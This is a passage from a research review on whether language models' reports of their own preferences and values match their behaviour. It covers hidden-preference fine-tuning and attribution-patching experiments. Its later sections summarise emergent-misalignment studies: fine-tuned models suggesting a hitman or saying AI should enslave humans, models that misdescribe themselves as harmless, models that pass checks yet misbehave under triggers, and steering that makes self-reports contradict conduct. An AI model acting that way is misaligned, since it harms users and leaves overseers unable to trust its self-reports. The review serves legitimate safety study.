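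10,100 / √(18,400 × 9,400) ≈ 0.77.

This correlation is high, but the model still gets the direction of two preferences wrong. It reports preferring cheap, large machines but chooses expensive, small ones.

Someone who knew nothing about Gregor might guess that he wants a quiet, cheap, large and fast machine with a long warranty, and write −60, −60, 40, 40 and 40. That guess would correlate 0.34 with the fitted weights by luck. For another character, the same guess would have an equally strong negative correlation, and over 100 characters with random weights these correlations should roughly cancel out. This is why the researchers used random weights and so many characters.

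### What GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each of 100 characters. Weights fitted to the models' choices on new pairs of options correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. The models' reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Training on examples of accurate reports later raised both of these correlations.

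The training was imperfect, so the models may have kept some of their original common-sense preferences, which they could have reported correctly by making a sensible guess. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions. The original models' answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' fitted weights, so common sense explains little of the result. It may explain more when models choose for characters they have not been trained on. Before any training on reports, the correlations between reported and fitted weights for these characters were 0.46 and 0.40, but a general idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would like could shape both the choice and the report.

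People do somewhat better on a similar task. In the studies of homes by Morris and colleagues, about half of the participants used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the average correlation was still 0.75 or higher.

The prompt about weights also included two options, and the model had to report how heavily it had weighed each attribute without stating its choice. Whatever part of the network normally evaluates the options could therefore be active while the model answered, but it may not be active when the model answers a general question about caution.

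Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims that models introspect, call this result the most carefully controlled positive one in the field. The model can't work out its preferences from its earlier choices, because it never sees those choices in the same conversation. But an outsider could estimate the weights from enough choices, as the researchers do, so the reports would not automatically meet the stricter definition of introspection that Song and colleagues propose.

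Singh and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning might have given the models stored knowledge about their preferences, which they look up when asked. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the training might have taught accurate reporting as a side effect, which would be a case of causal bypassing. They could not settle this from GPT-4o's outputs, and its weights are not public, so Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models.

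### Good choices before good reports

Five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, were trained on random preferences using a LoRA adapter on every layer. Before this training, all but the smallest described their choices better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. After it, the weights fitted to the models' choices had correlations of about 0.9 with the hidden preference weights. All five had therefore learned to choose well, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences accurately.

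The researchers then tuned the training of the 32-billion-parameter model, saved copies of the model (checkpoints) during training, and compared two of them.

| | Choices against hidden weights | Reports against choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The reports improved a great deal between the two checkpoints and the choices improved a little, even though none of the training examples asked for a report. However, the researchers tried 15 random combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average score on choices and reports. Training on choices alone can therefore produce the 0.83, but other settings might produce less.

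In the experiments on risk, choices and self-descriptions seemed to change together, but here a model could choose correctly for 100 characters and still be mostly unable to say what it was doing. The early checkpoint may have reported poorly partly because it could not access the weights it was using. When Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason in writing before answering, its reports were comparatively accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. Perhaps it tried out some choices in its reasoning and inferred the weights from them. Such a report would fail Lindsey's criterion of internality, because it would depend on text the model had written.

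The delay may be specific to Qwen3. In Google's Gemma-4 31B, accurate reports either developed together with accurate choices or not at all. In each run that learned to choose well, the correlation between reports and choices was either at least 0.8 or at most 0.3. The smaller Gemma-4 model's reports never became accurate.

### Moving preferences to earlier layers

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues cumulatively removed parts of the adapter, which has one part on each of the network's 64 layers. They started from the first layer in one series and from the last in another, and measured the choices and reports at each stage. If the preferences sit in particular layers, performance should drop when those layers lose their part of the adapter.

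The drop came five to six layers earlier in the late checkpoint than in the early one, so the preferences seemed to have moved towards the start of the network during training. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a network already has mechanisms for putting information it holds into words, and that these can use a preference only if it appears early enough. A transformer runs its layers in order, so a mechanism in layer 45, for example, can't use anything that layer 49 adds at the same token. Atkinson and colleagues don't explain why the preferences moved.

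Two checkpoints of one model differ in many ways, so the shift might have accompanied the better reports without causing them. The researchers therefore controlled the location directly by training Qwen3-14B again, which had failed to describe its preferences when they trained adapters on all 40 of its layers. This time they put adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers.

The model's reports of what it had learned were much more accurate when adapters were limited to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when later layers could change too. With this restriction, its choices still correlated at least 0.75 with the hidden weights.

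The improvement depends on which layers are trained, at least in this model, and having fewer numbers to train does not alone explain it. When the researchers left the first layers unchanged instead, which also makes the adapter smaller, the reports did not improve. They had roughly no correlation with the choices when training began halfway through the network or later, and a negative correlation when it began at layer 5, 10 or 15. Gemma-4, which is from another model family, gives some support, since an adapter with accurate reports also had its preferences in earlier layers than one with inaccurate reports.

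### How attribution patching works

Early storage could help a model report its preferences, but the reports might still use a different part of the adapter than the choices do. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributed to the reports and to the choices.

It is a fast approximation to activation patching, the kind of copying between runs that Gilg and colleagues used to find where Gemma's choices form. Suppose we want to know how a network completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". We run the network on this sentence, where the answer is "Mary", and on a second version where Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". We then copy one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the output moves from "John" towards "Mary", the component carries information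 about who gave the bag.

Each component needs a separate run, which takes too long for large networks. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The shortcut that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find out how to adjust a network. The backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, which is how much the output would change for each small unit of change in that activation. The estimated effect of replacing activation *a* with *a*′ is then

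effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × gradient at *a*.

If an activation is 2 in one run and 5 in the other, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimate is 0.3. For a vector of activations, we do this for each number and add up the results.

The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line. If the output is instead the square of an activation, and the activation goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. But the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the estimate is also 0, and an important component would appear irrelevant.

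Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points along the way. In the example, the gradients at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and their average of 1 gives the right answer. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined this technique with attribution patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that perform simple language tasks. The parts they found reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those found with attribution patching alone.

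It still isn't easy to tell which estimates to trust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in the plain method to how the rest of the network responds to a change, so inspecting the component itself helps little. Kramár and colleagues also found that the method can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Nanda recommends it for finding hypotheses to check with stronger methods. It compares well with the alternatives for that purpose, since attribution methods were among the best when Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared ways of locating the components that matter for a task.

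### Comparing the two tasks

Atkinson and colleagues modified the method to study what the adapter does. They increased the adapter from zero to full strength, rather than comparing two prompts, and divided the resulting change in the model's predictions among the adapter's parts. Each part got one score for choices, based on the prediction of the letter "A" or "B", and another for reports, based on the predictions of the digits in the five stated weights.

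They then measured the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores. If an adapter had three parts that scored 3, 1 and 0 on choices and 2, 1 and 0 on reports, the similarity would be 0.99. If the report scores were 0, 1 and 3 instead, it would be 0.10, because the part that matters most for each task does nothing for the other. The real lists have one entry for every output of every matrix that the adapter changes.

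To get many models to compare, the researchers trained pairs of small adapters, one on the frozen early checkpoint and one on the frozen late checkpoint. Each pair learned one new character from the same data with the same settings. The researchers kept 32 pairs that met three conditions: both models chose well, the late-checkpoint model's reports correlated above 0.9 with its choices, and the early-checkpoint model's reports correlated below 0.3 with its choices.

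The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). Ten pairs chosen at random showed a difference of 0.21, so the result did not depend on selecting the pairs.

The scores also show where in the network each task depends most on the extra adapter.

| | Peak layer for choices | Peak layer for reports |
|---|---|---|
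| Models with accurate reports | 38 | 38 |
| Models with inaccurate reports | 49 | 38 |

Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. In the models with inaccurate reports, the part of the adapter that mattered most for choices was 11 layers later. This fits the idea that their preferences were stored in layers too late to affect their reports.

Scores like these can be unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that even exact patching scores vary widely between inputs of the same kind, and that small changes in the data or settings can greatly change which components appear to matter. Atkinson and colleagues averaged over 50 prompts for each task, which should help with the variation between inputs. They also tested how the result changed with the number of points at which they took the gradient. The difference between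 the groups was only 0.06 to 0.10 with one to three points, but 0.26 to 0.31 with four to seven. The result therefore depends on using at least four points, though it is reasonably steady from four to seven.

A more serious problem is that every model with accurate reports was built on the late checkpoint, and every model with inaccurate reports was built on the early one. The comparison has 32 pairs but only two underlying models. Later training might have made the two tasks share more of the adapter for a reason unrelated to the reports' accuracy.

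A comparison within one model avoids this problem. The early checkpoint described some of its 100 characters much better than others, so the researchers tested whether those characters also had higher similarity scores. They did, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. Atkinson and colleagues call this "a sign of life", but it doesn't show how much of the large difference between the groups comes from the checkpoints.

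### Switching on parts of the adapter

Even if two lists of scores overlap, the overlapping parts may not have the same function. Hanna and colleagues similarly warn that a set of components can overlap heavily with the correct set and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues therefore followed their estimates with a direct intervention.

They ranked the matrices in a small adapter by their scores on one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. For example, they could switch on the matrices that mattered most for choosing Gregor's washing machines and see whether the model's report of his preferences began to look as it did with the whole adapter. They measured the share of the adapter's effect that came back as

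1 − *D*(full, partial) / *D*(full, none),

where *D* measures how much the predictions of two versions of the model differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The result is 0 if the chosen matrices have no effect on the difference and 1 if they do everything that the full adapter does.

Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the others to recover the same share. This is the study's best evidence that choices and reports depend on the same trained weights, because the researchers changed the network and observed the result. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the models with accurate reports, as we would expect if the two tasks shared much of the adapter. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from a few matrices that the scores picked out.

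The intervention shows that matrices important for one task are often enough to affect the other. Showing that they are also necessary would require removing them and asking for the report again.

### Correct confabulators

On average, models with accurate reports showed more sharing between the parts of the adapter used for choices and reports, but they varied a lot. Their similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a model one standard deviation below the group's average scored 0.08, the same as the average for the other group. Some models described their preferences almost perfectly while apparently using different parts of the adapter for choices and reports.

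Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a correct confabulator, whose report is accurate but not grounded. It could not have guessed five random weights from common sense, so training on choices would have had to store a description of the weights separately from whatever produces the choices. The similarity score may also be wrong for some models, because these methods are noisy.

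Retraining could settle whether the model's reports and choices use the same weights. Suppose a researcher made the model playing Gregor prefer cheap machines by changing only what its choices depend on. If the model were a correct confabulator before the change, it would still say afterward that Gregor likes expensive ones.

Reports can also be grounded but inaccurate, and the smaller Qwen3 models may be examples. By the end of training, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose well, but their reports were clearly negatively correlated with their choices. Because the learned preferences were random, the correlation should have been close to zero if the reports were unrelated to them. The reports must therefore have carried some information about the preferences, even though they tended to reverse them.

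This doesn't establish that the reports depend on whatever drives the choices, since training could also have stored a reversed description separately. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they speculate that a preference can take one form in early layers, which leads to accurate reports, and another in later layers, which leads to inaccurate ones. They suggest that the smaller models have only the later form. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores were negative when its first layers were frozen, which fits this idea.

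These models also make a high similarity score harder to interpret. A network could use the same weights for both tasks but reverse the sign before producing the report. The report could then be wrong despite a high score, which Atkinson and colleagues treat as sufficient evidence of accuracy. The score seems better suited to detecting grounding, and accuracy would need a separate check.

A report can be grounded even if it relies on the kind of stored knowledge that worries Singh and colleagues. If the adapter stores something like "Gregor hates noise and likes high prices", and the model uses this both to choose and to answer questions, the report is grounded, as it would be in Shiller's account of the risk-seeking models. But shared weights can't show that the network represents its own states, because two tasks can use the same information without either monitoring the other.

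### From Gregor Samsa to a model's own values

The method's most useful feature is that nobody has to understand the report. A model could state its weights in code or an unfamiliar language, and researchers could still compare the parts of the adapter involved. This might help with claims that are hard to check against behaviour, such as what a model would do in a very rare situation. Researchers would still need to know which choices the report was about and which tokens expressed the preference. That is simple when the answer is five numbers, but harder when a model describes its values in a paragraph.

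They would also need a way to interpret the score. Atkinson and colleagues knew the hidden weights, so they could confirm which reports were accurate. For a value that nobody can measure independently, anyone using the score would have to assume that it relates to accuracy in the same way. Because the scores of the two groups overlap, the method can distinguish groups of models but can't yet tell which group a single model belongs to.

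The preferences were unusually simple, since every character used a weighted sum of five attributes and the researchers kept only models that followed it closely. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their human participants chose this way, while the rest used shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. If a model's ordinary values depend on exceptions or thresholds, five fitted weights would describe its conduct poorly, and an honest report might look inaccurate.

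It is also unclear whether these are the model's preferences. The model is addressed as "you" but asked to imagine being Prometheus choosing a hotel. An accurate answer could be knowledge about a character, much as a novelist knows what a character would order. The difference may be small if Beckmann and Butlin are right that preferences belong to the persona a model is playing, and that the default Assistant is one such persona. But the experiments did not test the Assistant's preferences, which come from far more varied training than a few thousand choices.

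That training also makes the method harder to apply. When a preference comes from an adapter, researchers can switch the adapter off and compare the model with and without the preference. A preference for caution that developed during pretraining and post-training can't be removed this way, so to apply attribution patching, researchers would have to construct the comparison differently, for instance with pairs of prompts that differ only in how risky an option is. They would then have to find out whether the components that respond to the risk also affect what the model says about its caution.

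## Models whose reports and conduct come apart

Atkinson and colleagues found models that used much the same trained weights to make choices and to report their values. In other experiments, researchers changed a model's behaviour with little effect on how it described itself, or changed its self-description without affecting its behaviour. Some researchers fine-tuned models on harmful examples, which can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. Others steered models while they were gambling or filling in questionnaires.

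### Harmful training that spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans.

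An answer is misaligned if it goes against what people want from an assistant, for example by being malicious or deceptive. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. When narrow harmful training makes a model's general conduct misaligned, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

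Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, say for a security class. Since the insecure code was the same with or without the request, Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference. An assistant looks malicious if it quietly adds a security hole to a user's program, but not if the user asked for one.

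Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattering agreement with the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of these behaviours they showed. If two such models both report that they are misaligned, both may be right, but we would learn little from those reports about what either model will do.

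### Self-ratings that rise and fall with the harm

Emergent misalignment is a good test of value reports because the training changes a model's general character without describing it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether the models' self-reports reflect this change. They fine-tuned copies of three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then realigned the misaligned models by fine-tuning them on correct answers or secure code. With the three originals, this gave 15 models.

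To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten answers to each, and kept the score of the most harmful answer. They measured stated intentions with hypothetical questions, such as whether the model would rather reduce harm or accept it to reach its goals. Each model also rated itself between pairs of labels such as "harmless" and "harmful" by picking a label, by giving a rating or a number, and by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a label.

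Across the 15 models, self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.89 with stated intentions. A stated intention is itself a report, so this mainly shows that two kinds of report agree. The correlation between self-assessment and judged harmfulness was lower, at 0.79, but is still strong evidence that the self-ratings carry information about conduct. However, the design favours a high correlation. Harmful training made every model more harmful, and realignment at least partly reversed this in all but the smallest model trained on code, so any measure that rose and fell at the same stages would correlate with harmfulness.

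The averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), show where the match is loose.

| | Trivia, after harmful training | Trivia, after realignment | Code, after harmful training | Code, after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

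After realignment, the trivia models described themselves as nearly harmless, but their worst answers were still fairly harmful. The largest model had mostly recovered, with a harmfulness of 0.18, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about 0.55, not far below their 0.67 before realignment. A developer who relied on the smaller models' descriptions of themselves would have wrongly concluded that realignment had worked.

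Measured conduct can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common repairs, a model can pass standard tests but still be misaligned when certain contextual triggers appear. If such a model called itself aligned, its report would match the test results but be wrong about its disposition. Results on realignment are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to undo the harm almost immediately, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

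### Coherent and inverted personas

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether models' self-ratings match their conduct after other kinds of harmful training. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. They also asked each model whether it more closely resembled an AI system described as typically cautious, balanced and willing to decline harmful requests, or one that might regard gender equality as unnecessary. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the same six datasets.

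| Training data | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

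Weckauff and colleagues say that the models in the first three rows have coherent personas, because these models act harmfully and identify with the harmful system. They say the other three have inverted personas. The model trained on bad security advice gave harmful answers to the largest share of questions, but it identified with the cautious system every time.

The harmfulness figures count a question if at least one of ten answers was harmful, so they can be much higher than the share of answers that were harmful. If every answer had the same chance *p* of being harmful, the share of questions counted would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 65% when *p* is 0.10 and 97% when *p* is 0.30. Some questions provoke more harm than others, so the true average rate is higher than these values of *p*. But a model that answers harmfully one time in ten could fairly report that it resembles the cautious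 system more than the bigoted one. This might reconcile the insecure-code model's self-report with its harmfulness figure. The explanation is weaker for the security model, whose harmfulness figure was higher than those of the models that called themselves misaligned.

Making the models choose between two descriptions also exaggerates the contrast. When the inverted models rated themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they scored between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original Qwen scored 0.04, so the training had partly shifted their self-descriptions. A model that rates itself 0.35 will tend to pick the aligned description if it has to pick one, which hides the shift. The GPT-4.1 models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained on insecure code gave themselves a similar average of 0.36, so the two studies disagree less about insecure code than their conclusions suggest.

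In a further test, Weckauff and colleagues showed each model its own answer beside an alternative and asked which one it would be more likely to write. The coherent models picked their own harmful answers 88 to 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its harmful ones only 14%. Every pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so a model that simply preferred harmless text would get almost the same scores as the insecure-code model without recognising its own answers. The test therefore shows that the inverted models identify with harmless answers, which we knew from their choice of description, but it isn't separate evidence that they disown what they do.

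When the researchers instead asked the models to predict how harmful a judge would find their answer to a given question, the two groups did about equally badly. All six models overestimated the harm of their harmless answers and underestimated the harm of their harmful ones. Poor predictors tend to do this anyway, because their predictions stay close to the middle of the scale. The inverted models seem to overrate themselves much less when asked about a particular answer than when asked what kind of system they are.

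### The persona account

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through the characters that a network learned to imitate in pretraining. On their view, training a model on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. People who secretly put security holes in other people's programs are more likely than average to be malicious, so training a model to do this makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The same reasoning applies to a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might.

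Researchers have found evidence of such characters inside networks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature that strongly steers an ordinary model towards misalignment, and the pretraining documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI reports that misaligned reasoning models occasionally name the character they are playing, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthens features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakens features linked to the Assistant's identity. Steering single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal.

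If this account is right, a misaligned model can describe itself correctly without access to its internals, much as the text predictor in Shiller's example could answer questions as Spider-Man. Weckauff and colleagues therefore interpret the coherent models' self-reports as expressions of the persona in another setting, not necessarily as reports on internal states.

As with the risk-seeking models, such a report is grounded if one representation, something like "the Assistant is malicious", produces both the conduct and the self-description. If harmful training instead separately strengthened tendencies to do harm and to talk like a villain, the coherent models' reports would be accurate but not grounded. One way to test this is to weaken a persona feature and then ask the model about itself, which neither Vaugrante and colleagues nor Weckauff and colleagues did.

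The inverted models don't easily fit the simplest version of the account, because a malicious character seems to give their answers and a well-behaved one their self-descriptions. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful conduct without much affecting those behind self-description. Alternatively, the character may be lying. Someone who hides security holes in code is unlikely to admit to being malicious, whereas someone who tells a kayaker not to bother with a life jacket is openly reckless. This explanation would fit insecure code well, but it fits the models' other answers less well, because a careful liar would not praise discrimination to anyone who asked. Weckauff and colleagues leave open which property of the data separates the two groups.

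Weckauff and colleagues looked in the activations for a separation between conduct and self-assessment. For each model, they computed the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers, and the average difference between when the model rated itself as misaligned and when it rated itself as aligned. These two directions were almost at right angles in every model, as we would expect if the network encodes conduct and self-assessment separately. However, this was also true of the coherent models, whose reports matched their conduct, so it can't be what makes the inverted models different. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles unless something connects them. The two tasks also differed considerably, since one required opinions and advice and the other a label or a number. Weckauff and colleagues call the analysis preliminary,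 and they didn't test the effect of changing either direction.

Some researchers doubt that there is a coherent evil character. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. A normal model gives nearly the same answer every time and names its developer. Most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often got the developer wrong. Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful training breaks up the Assistant's character without replacing it with another. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) similarly found that harmful fine-tuning made models worse at role-play in general. When the models answered questionnaires in character, their answers became more extreme and varied more between attempts.

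This is compatible with models choosing the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials, because Weckauff and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the majority answer, which hides a good deal of variation between attempts. A model that chose the misaligned description on only 80% of attempts would still have a majority for it on about 97% of questions. A model can also be unsure of its name and maker and still consistently favour one of two descriptions. "Coherent" here means only that the report and the conduct point the same way.

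GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception. Its answers to "Who are you?" stayed mostly normal, but disturbed answers appeared when Tagade and colleagues told it to reply in the form of a Python string. Betley and colleagues had found that the same kind of instruction makes insecure-code models' answers to other questions more misaligned. In ordinary conversation, these models may describe themselves largely as the Assistant they were before the training on insecure code, and the changed character may show more when the text looks like code. This can't be the whole explanation for inverted personas, because legal and security advice is ordinary prose.

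Experiments with insecure code also show that knowing a habit is different from knowing one's character. In the earlier experiments on learned habits, models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. Qwen, after similar training, identified with the cautious and accurate system every time. These results come from different models, so they don't prove that one model can do both. But one model could do both if self-knowledge is as local as Bozoukov and colleagues believe, with a separate representation for each kind of task. It might then correctly answer "Do you write secure code?" without concluding anything about whether it is trustworthy.

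### Steering choices and self-ratings separately

Fine-tuning changes so much in a network that researchers can't easily tell which change affected the reports. Steering allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can add the same vector while a model makes choices and while it describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues did this for risk-taking in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

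The study measured conduct with two games psychologists use to test people. In the card game, a model faces 32 face-down cards. It is told how many are losing cards, how much each winning card pays and how much a losing card costs, and it gives in advance the number it would turn over. In the balloon game, each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model gives the number of times it would pump. For self-reports, the study used two questionnaires. One asks about 30 risky activities. The other is a general personality test that never mentions risk, scored using the typical profile of risk-takers (outgoing and open to experience, but less anxious, agreeable and conscientious).

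The researchers built some steering directions from descriptions of people, such as thrill-seekers, or from broad personality profiles. They built others from the model's own play, by comparing its activations on boards where it tended to turn over many cards with those where it turned over few. A third group came from instructions for the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". They also steered with random directions, and counted an effect as clear if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of those random directions. The table gives median effect sizes in those units. Each cell they counted is one method tried on one model with one game or questionnaire.

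| Source of the direction | Clear effects on choices | Typical size | Clear effects on self-ratings | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of traits | 0 of 40 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 to 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 to 33.4 |

Steering a model towards "thrill-seeker" changed what it called itself but not how many cards it turned over, and stronger steering didn't make the trait descriptions affect its choices.

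The result for trait descriptions has a precedent in prompting. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that telling a model to adopt a personality reliably changes how it rates itself but has little effect on what it does in behavioural tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that prompting studies can overstate the agreement between a model's self-ratings and its actions when both come from the same conversation, because a compliant model may endorse whatever policy the prompt contains. Kocielnik and colleagues avoided this by running the games and the questionnaires separately.

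### What the steering directions contain

Only the directions built from instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", seemed to change both the model's choices and its self-ratings. These directions might represent a general attitude to risk. They could also simply make large numbers more likely, since taking a risk in both games means giving a large number.

The researchers tested this by building twelve directions for surface features, including the wording of the task, large quantities and the format of the answer. They removed these directions from the steering vectors and steered again. The vectors built from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on choices (95% interval 18 to 47%), and the remaining effect was no longer clearly different from that of random steering at any strength. Removing the direction for large quantities may be too strict, since a model takes risks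 in these games by giving large numbers. But the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, so the control doesn't destroy every effect on play.

The directions that moved choices were also nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those that moved self-ratings. Adding a vector to the activations doesn't change their position along any direction orthogonal to it. As in the persona study, near-orthogonality alone would be unremarkable in a space with so many dimensions, but directions that moved the same kind of output were clearly more similar to one another than to directions that moved the other kind. When the researchers removed from the choice-moving vectors everything they shared with the self-rating directions, the vectors kept 92 to 97% of their effect on choices. This suggests that, at the point where the researchers added the vectors,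 the models' bolder choices had a almost entirely separate source from their descriptions of themselves as bold.

Vectors that are separate when they enter the network can still rely on the same processing later. Kocielnik and colleagues deleted one group of directions from the activations at every layer and steered with another group that affected the same kind of output. The steering effects fell to between 32 and 61% of their original size, a much larger loss than when they edited only the added vector. Some of this loss may come from damage to the models' general ability to produce a rating or a number. For self-ratings, deleting the surface features throughout the network eliminated the steering effect, but it also changed the models' answers without steering. The geometry therefore shows that the vectors are separate when they enter the network, but it is weaker evidence about how separate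 the later computations are.

Kocielnik and colleagues tried to make four models' reports contradict their choices, and succeeded in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Doing this requires access to the activations, which ordinary users of commercial models don't have. A questionnaire alone would mislead an auditor about how such a model behaves. The result shows that the link between reports and choices in these four models is not strong enough to prevent a contradiction.

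The steering results come close to a direct test of grounding. If a model's reports about risk depend on whatever drives its risky choices, steering that changes the choices should also change the reports, and here it mostly didn't. But neither questionnaire asked about the card game or the balloon, and a direction built from one game may change little beyond play in that game. A steered model could therefore turn over more cards and still be accurate when it reports being no keener than before on the risky activities in the questionnaire.

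People show a similar gap. In a large study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, scores on different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, while scores on behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. Risk may therefore be an especially hard case, and the result for models might not hold for a value such as honesty. The four models are also small, and the researchers read each choice as a single answer from the probabilities of the possible numbers. A larger model that reasons before it acts could consult its own stated policy. It would also be fairer to ask a steered model about the game it is playing, such as how many cards it usually turns over, and see whether that answer changes with its choices.

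## Training models to describe themselves

Nobody had trained the models with inverted personas to describe themselves correctly. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither pretraining nor the usual post-training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Perez and Long (2023) had proposed training models to describe themselves correctly in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*.

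"Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports" (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes a way to get evidence on whether AI systems have states that matter morally, such as pain and desires. It gives no weight to the self-reports of existing models, because models imitate what people write and human raters reward some answers over others. It proposes asking a model many questions about itself that have known answers, such as how likely it is to get a problem right, and training it on the correct answers. If the model learned to answer these from its internal states, it might also do so for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether it wants something.

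Perez and Long were not confident this would work. A model can answer some of the training questions without consulting its internal states, and the training might alter the states it was meant to reveal. Later experiments have run into both problems.

### Practice on hidden preferences

The clearest gains come from the characters with five random attribute weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 characters, then trained them on correct reports of those weights. They used one example for each of 50 characters, tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They also trained the models on reports about all 100 characters and tested them on 100 new ones, for whom the models had learned no particular preferences.

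| Correlation between reports and choices | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
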